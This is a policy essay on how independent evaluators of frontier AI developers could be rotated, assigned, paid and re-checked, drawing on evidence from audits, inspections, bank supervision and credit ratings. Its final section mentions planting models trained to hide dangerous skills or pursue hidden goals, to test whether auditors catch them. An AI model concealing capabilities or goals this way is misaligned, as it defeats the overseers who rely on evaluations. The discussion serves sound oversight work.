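Other studies of partner rotation disagree with Gipper and colleagues, and with each other. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) compared a new partner's first two years with the old partner's last two, also in the United States, and found worse financial reporting under the new partner. The difficulties were mainly in the first year at the four biggest audit firms but lasted at least three years at smaller firms. Gipper and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they compared each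 client with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between clients. That is a good reason to give their study more weight when judging the effect on the average audit. The difference between large and small firms still matters for AI, because every specialist evaluator is tiny by the standards of accounting firms.

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that audits in China were better in the years immediately around a compulsory change of partner, the opposite of what Litt and colleagues found. It judged quality by audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a client's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments are unusually direct evidence, because most studies have to infer an auditor's work from the final accounts, in which a company that made no errors looks much like one whose auditor caught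 them all.

An improvement before the handover most likely happens because the outgoing partner expects a colleague to go through the files and would prefer to fix any problems first. It can't come from the successor's new perspective, because the successor hasn't reviewed the work yet. In the earlier calculation, the expected review raises *p*, the chance of exposure, even before the successor arrives.

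Gipper and colleagues point out that American auditors already face strict oversight and a serious risk of lawsuits, which leaves less for rotation to add than in China. Evaluators licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have broad immunity from lawsuits and no routine inspections. The Chinese result may therefore be the better guide to them, though the two countries differ in too many ways to be sure.

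### Changing the whole firm

Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, far longer than most countries. An audit firm served a three-year term, which the client could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years.

Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, measured the effects of compulsory rotation in Italy. An incoming audit firm charged 16% less than normal in its first year while working 17% more hours, so it earned about 28% less per hour. In later years it charged enough above the normal fee to more than recover the discount. Outgoing firms did not slack off, but they raised their final fee by 7%. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence doesn't support compulsory rotation.

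Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied the same country. They predicted that audits would be best in the third term, because an auditor wants the client to renew after each of the first two terms but cannot be renewed after the third. Bocconi University's account of the study reports that the findings confirmed this prediction.

Both Italian studies found that audits improved late in an auditor's tenure, but they explain it differently. Most of the improvement should come between the first term and the second if auditors merely learn on the job, but in the third if they become more independent once they can no longer be reappointed. A better final term fits the second explanation somewhat more closely and is consistent with the falling thresholds in the five-year example, though learning could still account for part of it. Both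 studies compare early and late years under the same rotation rule, so neither can show how good Italian audits would have been without the rule.

Since 2006 Italy has required partners as well as firms to rotate, so researchers can test what changing the firm adds. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio found no additional benefit after accounting for changes of partner. Changing partners seemed to improve both the accounts and investors' confidence in them. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, cautions that new partners might do better work partly because a rival firm will eventually take over the files, in which case abolishing firm rotation would make partner rotation less effective too.

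Gipper and colleagues' study of American audits included 431 changes of audit firm, nearly all of them presumably voluntary, since no rule required them. In their first year with a client, new firms were more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's internal controls, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firms' own work. The first result could reflect a fresh perspective, but the second is hard to explain except by inexperience. Companies that change auditors by choice are often in trouble, though, so a compulsory change might be less disruptive.

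*The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015), a review of the research, concluded that studies had not shown that the benefits of changing audit firms outweigh the costs. Its publisher is an institute belonging to EY, one of the audit firms that would lose clients under mandatory rotation. Still, the individual studies support the same conclusion.

### Firm rotation in law

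Governments have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. In 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on making audit firms rotate. Many companies and auditors objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid any such rule, and the PCAOB abandoned the idea. The European Union's 2014 reform, by contrast, requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. Member states may allow longer if the company puts the work out to tender or hires two auditors jointly.

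South Africa's audit regulator also adopted a ten-year limit. The Supreme Court of Appeal struck it down in 2023 because the regulator's governing law gave it no power to impose one. A rotation rule made under the FRONTIER Act's general rule-making power would run a similar risk. A legislature that wants evaluators to rotate would be safer writing the limit, or an express power to set one, into the statute.

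The EU's Digital Services Act already limits how long an organisation can audit the same technology company. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, which they must also publish. It disqualifies any organisation that has audited the same company for more than ten consecutive years. These duties began in 2023, so the limit cannot disqualify any auditor before 2033.

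A ten-year term is a long time in AI. An evaluator hired when Anthropic was founded in 2021 could have assessed every model the company has released and would still have several years left to serve.

### Inspectors who come back

Familiarity is hard to study in auditing, because nobody can observe the true state of a company's books and a change of auditor usually changes several things at once. It is easier to study in restaurant and factory inspections, where an inspector works from a list of possible violations, visits many sites, and sometimes returns to the same one.

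Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used records of restaurant inspections in Florida to compare new inspectors with returning ones. Each inspector visited many restaurants, so Jin and Lee could estimate how strict each one generally was and separate that from the effect of being new to a restaurant. After this adjustment, a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. They attribute the gap to attention, which is highest on an inspector's first visit.

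In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. They found that audit teams reported fewer violations of the brands' labour and safety codes when a member had audited the factory before.

These results are the best evidence that familiarity by itself makes people notice fewer problems, or at least record fewer. A Florida inspector doesn't depend on the restaurant for fees, so the unrecorded violations probably have little to do with money. Rotation could therefore help even where a public body pays the evaluator. Since it is individuals who become familiar with what they inspect, rotating staff within an organisation should provide much of this benefit without replacing the organisation.

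A restaurant inspector loses little by moving on, because commercial kitchens are much alike and follow the same rules. An auditor who leaves a multinational bank takes away years of knowledge about its subsidiaries and accounting systems. This difference probably explains much of why rotation looks better in inspection than in accounting. The more the work depends on knowing a particular client, the more expensive it is to replace the person doing it.

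### Taking turns

Many American banks have two supervisors, one state and one federal. Since the mid-1990s the two have often taken turns examining the bank on site, 12 or 18 months apart. Every examination ends in a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used these ratings from 1996 to 2010 to find out which supervisor was more lenient.

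Comparisons of how strict bank supervisors are usually fail because banks can choose their regulators. Good ratings may mean that the supervisor is soft or that its banks are sound. Alternating supervisors solves this problem because both examine the same bank on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition.

Suppose, for example, that banks are slowly weakening, so that a fair rating would rise by 0.1 on average between examinations, and that federal examiners rate the same bank 0.2 higher (more harshly) than state examiners do. The average rating then rises by 0.3 when a federal examination follows a state one and falls by 0.1 when a state examination follows a federal one. These changes differ by 0.4, and half of that is the true gap in strictness, 0.2. The banks' decline adds 0.1 to both changes, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

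Federal supervisors rated banks much more harshly than state supervisors did. They issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, the grades that signal serious concern, while state supervisors issued 55% of upgrades. Average ratings worsened at federal examinations and partly recovered at the state examinations in between. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which depend most on an examiner's judgement.

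Agarwal and colleagues also examined why state supervisors were more lenient. They were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy, and some lacked the money and skilled staff to be tougher. The researchers found no sign that examiners were seeking jobs at the banks. An AI evaluator could also be lenient for well-meaning reasons, such as not wanting to delay a useful medical model.

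When two supervisors disagree, the stricter one might be seeing problems that aren't there. Bank failures help to show which one is right. States whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more failures, and individual banks with a wide gap between the two supervisors' assessments were more likely to fail later.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same calendar as a natural experiment in the 2008 financial crisis. As the crisis began, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. Correia and colleagues' 2026 slides show that the two groups had been almost identical at the end of 2007, each with an average rating of 1.58. Supervisors soon became so busy that they concentrated on banks already marked as troubled, and the first examination therefore shaped what followed for years.

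Banks that happened to get the stricter examiner were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% failed overall. But those that failed closed about a year sooner, and the public insurance fund lost roughly nine cents less per dollar of the bank's assets. Correia and colleagues suggest that earlier closure may have stopped some failing banks from taking desperate risks, but also that stricter examiners probably closed some banks while they were still in better shape. One drawback was that banks under stricter supervision lent less during the crisis, including to ordinary businesses.

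For an AI regulator, the most troubling part of alternating between a strict and a lenient evaluator is the luck involved. The strict evaluator is guaranteed a turn eventually, but a dangerous model may arrive during the lenient one's turn.

Alternation can also weaken supervision. Banks faced both supervisors in each period before the two began alternating. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternation was significantly more lenient than having the tougher supervisor present in every period. Some banks also seem to have tidied their accounts as a federal examination approached, which is easy when examinations follow a fixed calendar.

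### Rotation when evaluators are few

Rotating evaluators brings in a fresh perspective but loses knowledge, and the speed of AI development makes that loss less serious in one way and more serious in another. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. An evaluator's detailed knowledge of last year's model is therefore less useful than a financial auditor's knowledge of last year's accounts, so less is lost when the evaluator leaves. But a newcomer's mistakes matter more. The FRONTIER Act would require a report at least every six months, so an evaluator that needs a year to learn the job would write at least two reports while still learning, possibly on several new models.

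Those early mistakes would also tend to be lenient. To show that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to try hard to get that help from it, using the right prompts, tools and expert guidance. An inexperienced team that tries and fails can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the attempt was poor. So a rotation rule meant to reduce leniency could also cause some, especially in the first report after each handover.

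Rotation would do less harm in some parts of the job than in others. A team that has tested whether one company's model can plan a cyberattack can run the same test at the next company with some adaptation, but judging whether a company's managers take safety seriously requires knowing the company for a long time. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews, and fast-changing ones through automatic monitoring and whenever a major change occurs. Rotation could follow the same division. The teams that test models could move every year or two, while an organisation that reviews governance could stay longer and change its lead assessor.

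The harder constraint is the number of evaluators. If an evaluator may serve a developer for *T* years and must then stay away for *C* years, the developer needs at least 1 + *C*/*T* qualified evaluators, rounded up. Five years on and five off, the rule for American audit partners, requires two evaluators. Two years on and four off requires three, and one year on and four off requires five. Each must be able to do the whole job, have staff available and be free of conflicts of interest. The field has only a handful of specialised groups, some of which cover only one type of risk, so a developer may not be able to find even three.

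A pool that only just meets the minimum also lets everyone know years ahead who will come next, which gives the developer plenty of time to win that evaluator over. An evaluator that exposes its predecessor's mistakes can expect the same treatment when the predecessor returns, so two or three organisations that keep inheriting each other's clients might well come to avoid criticising each other's old reports. The Chinese partners who seem to have tidied up before a handover belonged to a profession with thousands of members, so evaluators in such a small pool may not behave the same way.

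With a larger pool, the developer can again choose its evaluator, so each rotation is an opportunity for evaluator shopping. An evaluator about to lose one frontier developer as a client will look for work from the others, and a reputation for being difficult would make that work harder to get. Its *b* then includes the next client's fees as well as the present client's. Rotation works much better if someone other than the developer picks the successor, as in South Korea, where the financial regulator periodically appoints listed companies' auditors.

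Alternation would need only two evaluators for each developer, or one private evaluator and a government body. It would be much less useful for measuring leniency than it is in banking, because there are so few developers, whereas Correia and colleagues had thousands of banks. Suppose one evaluator passes 90% of comparable models and another passes 80%. A researcher would need nearly 200 reports from each evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. If four developers each received two reports a year, it would take about 49 years to collect both sets.

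Counting separate findings in each report, as Florida does with violations, would give an answer sooner than comparing verdicts. But both evaluators would have to work from the same list, and the FRONTIER Act lets each IVO propose its own benchmarks and methods, so one evaluator could report fewer problems than another because it ran different tests.

A licensing authority could at least avoid the repeated rise and fall seen in bank ratings by keeping any serious problem one evaluator finds on the record until that evaluator, or the authority itself, agrees that the developer has fixed it. The more lenient evaluator could then add to the other's findings during its turn but not erase them.

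The easiest form of rotation is to change the lead assessor, which needs no additional organisations. Even this is harder in a group of 20 people than in an audit firm with hundreds of partners. The American evidence suggests that the incoming assessor should work alongside the outgoing one for at least one report, and that the rest of the team should change at a different time. Overlap between two rival organisations would be more awkward, because each may regard its tests as trade secrets. If the licensing authority required every evaluator to leave behind its test records, including failed attempts, a successor could start from those and find out how hard its predecessor had looked for problems.

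## Letting someone other than the developer choose and pay

A rotation rule makes an evaluator leave, but the developer still picks the next one, so evaluator shopping can continue.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a rotation rule barred audit firms from measuring pollution at the same industrial plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors still made up readings to suit the plants that hired them. Officials may not have enforced the rule, but even strict enforcement would have left each plant free to choose another obliging auditor.

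### When the client chooses

Investors used to pay the big American credit rating agencies for their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

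Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the increase, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the change more favourably, finding that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. A company that pays for its rating may also tell the agency more, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. But this is a weak argument for letting AI developers pay, since a law can compel them to share information whoever pays the evaluator.

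*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that ratings paid for by investors can be biased in favour of the positions those investors hold. Having someone other than the developer pay for an evaluation therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate result.

Competition may make matters worse. The rating agency Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where it grew faster, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less informative to investors. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as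 companies it rated investment grade, but when Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

One explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, much as in Strausz's model of certifiers that split a market. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth using a different method to account for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

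Vehicle testing provides firmer evidence, because researchers can see customers leave. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, at a price the state fixes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency. The effect was greatest for the cars whose results a mechanic could most easily manipulate.

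These garages couldn't compete on the price of a test, but a satisfied customer might bring them repair work worth thousands of dollars. Fixing the fee therefore does little to prevent leniency while the client can still go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues also found that new garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, probably because they had few regular customers. Most evaluators under an AI licensing scheme would also be new to the business.

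### Ways to take the choice away

Someone else can choose the evaluator, either at random or by decision. Separately, someone else can pay the evaluator or set its fee.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choice by the developer, and favouritism by the authority | The evaluator drawn may lack the right skills |
| Appointment by the regulator | Choice by the developer | A captured regulator can appoint lenient evaluators |
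| Payment from a common fund | A developer withholding or increasing the fee | If developers still choose, evaluators still need to please them |
| A fee fixed in advance | Haggling over price by either side | The evaluator can keep the money and do less work |

Suppose there are six licensed evaluators, two of them lenient. A developer that knows which they are can hire a lenient one every time. If evaluators are instead assigned at random, the developer has a one-in-three chance of getting a lenient one each time, and about a 4% chance of getting one three times in a row. Evaluators also can't win business by being known as lenient, so the two may become stricter.

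That protection weakens quickly if developers can reject evaluators without giving a reason. If a developer strikes out three of the four strict evaluators, its chance of drawing a lenient one rises from one in three to two in three. A developer should be able to object to a real conflict of interest, but the authority would have to judge the objection.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her co-authors tested several of these arrangements together, and their study is still the most direct evidence that they can work. Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample its air and water emissions.

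Regulators, auditors and plant owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing one honestly cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 in the ordinary system. The new rules had four parts:

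- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same spots in the plant, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

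Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could see how much auditors there had been hiding. The back-checks found 56% of readings at these plants within the legal limits, 29 percentage points less than the auditors had reported.

The clearest signs that auditors had invented readings were in the figures for airborne particles. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

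| Particle readings just below the limit | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants it was assigned. The new rules therefore did not merely attract more honest auditors. This should also encourage designers of AI licensing schemes, since the first licensed evaluators will probably include some that have worked for developers under private contracts.

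About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit. More honest reports changed behaviour only where a bad report had consequences. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, many critical reports on AI developers would have few consequences.

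### Why the parts work together

The researchers applied all the new rules to every plant in the treated group, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. They would have needed many more plants to test the rules separately.

Two patterns provide clues. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Once back-checks began at ordinary plants, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at those plants, but not at treated ones. They had apparently realised that someone might now check their readings at ordinary plants too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

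Each part would probably do little alone. With random assignment but no back-checks, an auditor could take the fee and invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would still attract clients even if their work were back-checked. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid only 24,000 rupees, they could not afford to do the work. Better pay also increases what auditors would lose with their licences, which is *V* in the incentive condition.

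The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers and auditors might eventually collude. The regulator's leaders still approved random allocation, set fees and re-checks by academic auditors in 2012, and the changes took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits which plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL, a research network that includes the study's authors, gives no figures on how accurate the statewide audits are.

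### Assignment in American and Korean finance

In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to take the choice of rating agency away from banks that packaged loans into securities. The plan, by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker, would have created a board under the SEC to assign an agency for each security's first rating. Investors' representatives would have held most of the seats. The board could have used a lottery or a rota and given more work to agencies with better records, but it could not have considered the issuer's preference.

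Congress weakened the plan in the final Dodd–Frank Act, telling the SEC to study the idea for two years and then create an assignment system as the agency judged necessary or appropriate. Opponents argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and suggested a public discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never proposed an assignment system.

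The first objection has some force, because an evaluator that gets a steady share of assignments regardless of quality has little reason to invent better tests. Giving more assignments to evaluators that do well on re-tests would address that. The episode also shows the risk of leaving assignment for an agency to adopt later, as Anthropic's framework might. A new agency may never adopt it if there are hundreds of other rules to write and every large developer opposes this one.

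South Korea went further in 2017, when it changed its audit law after a huge accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo. A listed company may choose its own auditor for six years, and then the financial regulator appoints one for the next three. The first appointments covered accounts for 2020. The regulator sorts companies and audit firms by size before matching them, so that it doesn't assign a tiny firm to a company as large as Samsung.

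The country already had a narrower scheme in which the regulator appointed auditors mainly for companies with warning signs, such as heavy debt. Kim and Yi, in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009), found that companies with appointed auditors used less aggressive estimates in calculating their reported profit. Because troubled companies differ from healthy ones in many ways, this is only moderate evidence for appointing every company's auditor.

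There is less evidence on the newer scheme. In IMD business school's yearly survey of executives, South Korea's accounting and auditing rose from last of 63 countries in 2017 to 37th in 2021, then fell to 53rd in 2022. A ranking that moves this much probably reflects news coverage as well as audit quality, and the 2017 law made several other changes at the same time.

The most consistent effect has been higher fees. Jeong, Jung and Lee (2005) found that appointed auditors charged more under the older scheme, and companies made the same complaint about the new one. A company that can't refuse its auditor is in a weak position to bargain. Some of the extra money may pay for extra work. The Gujarat researchers avoided the bargaining problem by setting the fee before anyone knew which auditor would get which plant. South Korea's regulator reviewed the scheme in 2023 and kept the six-and-three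 pattern. In 2024, it proposed exempting companies with strong internal oversight of their audits.

The Korean design also lets companies choose their own auditor for two-thirds of the cycle. Applied to AI, it would let a developer keep a lenient evaluator for six years. AI would be better suited to a shorter cycle in which the developer could not hire the appointed evaluator for the next period of free choice.

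### Who pays AI evaluators now

AI evaluators are funded by a mixture of charity and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations and has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Developers still control its access to unreleased models.

AVERI also relies on donors, who have interests too, even if none of them needs a particular model to pass. It had raised about $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from people who work or used to work at frontier AI companies. One of its backers, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and would gain business if audits became common.

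METR, AVERI, Transluce, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to report. If all evaluators insisted on the same conditions, a developer couldn't get one to relax them by threatening to hire another. But the standard is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes it can hire an evaluator who hasn't signed up. A licensing authority could prevent this by making similar conditions part of every licence.

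Charitable donations are unlikely to cover compulsory evaluations of every frontier developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund instead. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

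They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, could start the fund. That would be quick, but voluntary contributors can threaten to stop paying. If four companies each provide a quarter of the money, a harsh report on one of them puts a quarter of the budget at risk. A compulsory levy would be safer. Even then, developers as a group would prefer easy evaluations, so they should have little influence over who runs the fund.

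Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including regulators, insurers and business customers, but don't recommend any of them because there is so little evidence on how they perform. They call for urgent research instead. Their caution is reasonable, though the Gujarat results are strong enough to justify piloting assignment and central payment together.

### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

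Anthropic imagines government agencies rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assigning the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take certain jobs. Assigning evaluators does not remove the temptation of those jobs.

Rating evaluators on their public reasoning is risky because an evaluator could write an excellent report about a shallow set of tests. The Gujarat researchers could judge an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but no instrument gives the true probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. An AI authority would have to read the reports and also re-test specific results, such as whether a model could complete a certain cyberattack.

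Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to draw from. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms that could all do much the same job, but AI evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for instance, concentrates on biological risks, and Apollo Research on deception. The authority could hold a separate draw for each kind of test and appoint a lead evaluator to combine the results. If only one qualified group covers biological weapons, the authority would have to appoint it while helping others to enter the field.

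A flat fee would be harder to set than it was in Gujarat. Pollution auditors take a known number of samples, but an evaluator that finds the first hint of deception in a model may need another month to understand it. If the fee is fixed for the whole job, the evaluator has to cover the cost of that extra work. The fund could instead set daily rates and a minimum amount of work in advance, and approve extra days when an evaluator finds something worrying. The developer should have no part in that approval.

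### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an IVO chosen and paid by a developer has the wrong incentives, and that governments should instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would judge how risky a developer is before setting its premium, and would lose its own money if it were too lenient.

The arrangement has a long history. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 business owners responded by forming an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the origin of the TÜV inspection companies. An Institute for Law & AI essay, whose author works for an AI insurance company, explains that insurers often act like regulators because lower risks let them offer cheaper policies and win customers. Once they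 have sold a policy, every accident they prevent also saves them money.

A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be charging too little for its cover. It would soon notice this if accidents were frequent, as car crashes are, but it might not if they were rare catastrophes. If a developer has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a disaster each year, an insurer that ignores the risk completely has a 98% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers could collect bonuses throughout that time.

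Insurers also have little reason to prevent losses above the cover they sell. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the law requires it to carry $10 billion of cover. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so it would not want to spend more than that on making the developer safer. Raising the required cover to $1 trillion wouldn't help, because no insurer could pay such a claim.

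Insurers also need to know what they are insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never learned to check their customers' security well enough to improve it. CSIS is discussing companies that use AI, but an insurer of frontier developers would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

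Most supporters therefore want government to cover the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. This makes the system affordable, but it gives the insurer less reason to care about the disasters that frontier evaluations are meant to prevent.

Trout (2024) would leave insurers out of that top layer. Developers above a certain scale would have to join a government programme that covers disasters and charges each developer according to its risk, which could reward safety directly. But the government would have to estimate the risk, and developers would lobby for a low estimate. Trout also accepts that the financial argument fails for threats to human survival, since no government could pay for those afterwards either.

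Investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest in normal years and can lose their value in a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes adding a surcharge to the interest each developer pays, based on an index of its safety practices. An independent assessor would have to compile this index, which the article compares to a credit rating. If developers could choose and pay the assessor, they would have the same influence over it that bond issuers gained over S&P in 1974.

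## Re-testing a sample of evaluators' work

Even an evaluator independent of the developer can save effort by testing less. The Gujarat auditors knew that an engineering college might soon re-measure emissions from the same chimney. A licensing authority for AI evaluators would need a similar threat, and since it can't repeat every test, it would have to re-test a sample.

Checking a modest sample can be enough to find bad work. Suppose a report rests on 40 test results, four of which are worthless because the evaluator rushed the tests. An authority that picks eight results at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat, has a 61% chance of picking at least one of the four. Whether it then recognises the bad work depends on how it checks.

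### Records, repeats and known answers

The cheapest way to check an evaluator's work is to read its records. The authority asks for the test plan, the logs of every attempt (including failures), the hours that staff spent and any correspondence with the developer. Reviewers then judge whether the work supports the conclusion. They might find that an evaluator tried a dozen prompts where a serious attempt would have taken thousands, or that a worrying result disappeared from the report after a call with the client. But the evaluator can leave things out of its records or invent them, and well-kept records don't guarantee that the test was well designed.

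A second team can instead repeat the tests and compare its results with the original. It needs the same version of the model, the same tools and scoring rules, and a similar computing budget. This can expose an invented result that looks convincing on paper, but honest results can also differ by chance. If a model has a 40% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, two honest teams could easily get scores as much as 19 percentage points apart. A team that faithfully copies a weak method will also get the same false reassurance as the first team, so the authority should let the second team spend part of its time attacking the model in its own way. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to automate their procedures and make them reproducible wherever feasible, which would make exact repeats cheap and leave more money for these new attacks.

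The authority can also give an evaluator cases whose right answer the authority knows. It might train a model to conceal a dangerous skill, or remove an important safeguard from a set of safety documents. It has to include some sound cases too, because otherwise an evaluator that flagged every case would get a perfect score. The authority then measures the share of planted failures that the evaluator finds and the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. An outside body tests American medical laboratories in a similar way several times a year, by sending them samples whose contents it knows.

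Anthropic researchers tried something similar with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, so its failure is only weak evidence that it lacked skill.

Known-answer cases are expensive to build, and each becomes useless once its answer leaks. They include only the failures that the authority thinks to plant. An evaluator that recognises a known-answer case will also work harder on it than on an ordinary job.

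### How many known failures are enough

Suppose an evaluator misses one failure in five and its misses are independent. The authority would need to plant 14 failures to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a miss, since the chance that the evaluator finds all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. For an evaluator that misses one failure in ten, the authority would need 29.

The authority still has to interpret what it sees, and even a very good evaluator misses something occasionally.

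| Planted failures missed, out of 14 | Evaluator that misses one in five | Evaluator that misses one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 75% |
| One | 15% | 22% |
| Two or more | 80% | 3% |

A single miss is more common among the good evaluators. If eight of ten licensed evaluators are good and two are weak, an evaluator with exactly one miss is more than five times as likely to be good as weak. Two or more misses are much stronger evidence of a problem.

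Even a very low score doesn't show whether an evaluator is biased or incompetent. An evaluator that hides one failure in five to please its clients scores the same as one that lacks the skill to find it. Known-answer cases are especially poor at detecting bias, because an evaluator that recognises the authority's case has no fee to protect and good reason to do its best. The authority learns more by combining checks. If an evaluator finds 13 of 14 planted failures but misses an obvious one in a paying client's model, incompetence is a less plausible explanation. Its records might show whether someone noticed the failure and left it out.

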